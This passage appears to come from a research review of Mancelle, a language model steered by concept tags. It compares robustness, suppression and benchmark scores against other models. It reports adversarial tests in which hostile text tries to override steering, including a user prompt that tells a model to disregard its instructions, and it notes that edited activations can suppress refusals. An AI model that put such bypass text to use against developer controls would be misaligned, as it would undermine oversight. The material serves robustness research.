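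| Mancelle-3B, tags from a description | 23% | 15% |
| Qwen, prompting | 11% | 7% |
| SmolLM3, prompting | 16% | 17% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 39% | 21% |

Mancelle was about as vulnerable as the other models, and prompted Qwen was less vulnerable. The estimates are rough (the 39% for Mancelle has a 95% interval from 17% to 46%), but they show no sign of an advantage for Mancelle. The tags take effect through the decoder's activations, which the encoder's one-way connection doesn't protect.

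Hostile text might also manipulate the tags that the model predicts for itself. The attack tests provide little evidence about this because they used full steering strength, at which the user's tags replace the predicted ones throughout the reply. Unsteered and partly steered replies still depend on the predicted tags.

### The same recipe with and without tags

Pythia differs from Mancelle in training text, tokenizer and design, so the best evidence about the method comes from the team's own smaller models. Mancelle-400M has 412 million parameters. One ordinary model has 399 million and a somewhat larger decoder than Mancelle-400M. Another has 286 million and the same decoder as Mancelle-400M, but no encoder. The team trained all three on the same documents and finetuned them on the same conversations.

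| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-400M, tags from examples | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| Mancelle-400M, tags from a description | 1.45 | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary 399M model, LoRA | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary 399M model, prompting | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary 399M model, difference of means | 1.43 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The 286-million-parameter model did about as well as the 399-million one. After the three kinds of attack on the input, Mancelle-400M's concept score was between 1.25 and 1.50 with tags from examples, while no method on either ordinary model scored above 0.93. The ordinary models kept about the same share of their starting scores, but those scores were low.

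Mancelle-400M also scored higher for the concept than the much larger Mancelle-3B. The team trained the smaller model before cutting the list of units from 2,074 to 844. The finer list may have helped, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The smaller model paid a high price in general ability. These are percentages of correct answers, without steering:

| Test | Mancelle-3B | Pythia-2.8B | Mancelle-400M | Ordinary 399M | Ordinary 286M |
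|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 55.0 | 59.6 | 23.4 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 42.4 | 41.4 | 24.6 | 31.4 | 27.4 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 35.0 | 38.6 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.0 | 15.2 | 1.2 | 10.4 | 11.0 |

At 3 billion parameters the gaps are small, and some may be due to chance because each test has 500 questions or fewer. The team attributes these gaps to repeated training text, but that doesn't explain the 400M comparison. According to the reported step counts, Mancelle-400M and the 399M model both went through their text two to three times, yet Mancelle-400M did no better than guessing on the three multiple-choice tests.

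A smaller decoder can't be the reason either, since the 286M model has the same decoder. Splicing doesn't seem to be the reason, because it hardly affected general scores in the team's ablation. The remaining explanation is the tag input itself, perhaps because the model's own predicted tags are poor. Mancelle-3B's much smaller deficit suggests that the deficit shrinks with scale or with better finetuning, but the two models differ in both, so comparing them can't show which matters.

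### Steering away from a concept

Developers often want to keep something out of the text, so the team built a version of the test in which a normal answer would contain the concept, then tried to remove it. When they reversed the signs of Mancelle's tag values, its answers lost more of the concept for a given loss of quality than the other models' answers did.

None of the attacks covered this kind of steering. They tested whether text can remove a subject the user asked for, but a safety application would more often depend on whether text can bring back something the developer has suppressed.

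Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran that test on steering vectors in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They trained each vector on pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without, so that adding the vector favors the reply with the concept and removing it favors the other. They then suppressed 20 simple rules while the user's message told the model to disregard its instructions. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the vector scored 0.734 out of 2, and a system prompt placed before the message scored 0.275. Without such an attack, and on a different set of concepts, prompting was better at suppression, scoring 1.258 to the vector's 1.031.

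### Tags, separate channel or splicing

Those vectors also act from outside the text, but in models pretrained without tags. Some of Mancelle's resistance to hostile prompts may therefore come from keeping the control out of the prompt, regardless of how the model was pretrained.

On ordinary prompts, the Pythia model that reads lists of units scored 1.13, almost the same as the 1.10 that Mancelle reached with the same kind of information, uncorrected values from a description. But the Pythia model lost much more under attack. Either the separate channel or the tagged pretraining could explain this, because Pythia had neither. Pythia also received at most four units, while Mancelle can take up to 96.

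Splicing is a less likely source of the robustness. It made the 400M model easier to steer but no better at withstanding searched text.

The matched comparison changes the tags, the encoder and the prediction of upcoming tags together, so it supports the whole recipe without showing which part is responsible. The missing experiment would pretrain an ordinary decoder with the same units written into its text as control tokens, much as Castillo and colleagues describe the "good" and "bad" tokens of Korbak's team. If that model withstood the attacks as well as Mancelle, the separate encoder would be unnecessary. A second model, with the encoder added only during finetuning, would show whether the tags have to be there from the start.

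### What a concept score leaves out

Making a reply mention circuits is very different from making it honest. The judge checks for the concept in the text, and a reply can talk about honesty while stating something false. *AxBench* took its concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

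A method that steers well toward a broad concept can still fail at a specific one. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested targets at three levels of detail, such as expressing autonomy, expressing it through self-directed choices, and using the word "self-authored". On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, difference-of-means vectors scored 2.76 out of 4 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the most specific, while prompting stayed near 3 at all three. Mancelle hasn't been tested this way. Each of its units merges many features, so they may not be able to represent a request for an exact word.

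Safety behaviors are harder to steer separately than subjects are. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) edited the activations of three models to change one behavior and measured the effect on others. Suppressing refusals was the easiest change to make, and it lowered accuracy on simple moral questions by up to 26%. Attempts to reduce made-up facts had modest effects and shifted the models' political answers unpredictably, sometimes to the right and sometimes to the left.

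Castillo's team measured side effects only through the instruction and fluency ratings, and ran the knowledge tests on unsteered models. A steered reply could therefore be factually wrong without losing any points, as long as it was fluent and relevant. The finetuning conversations were meant to prevent such errors, since each steered reply in them had to keep the correct answer. Running MMLU with unrelated concepts switched on would show whether Mancelle learned to keep its answers correct while being steered.
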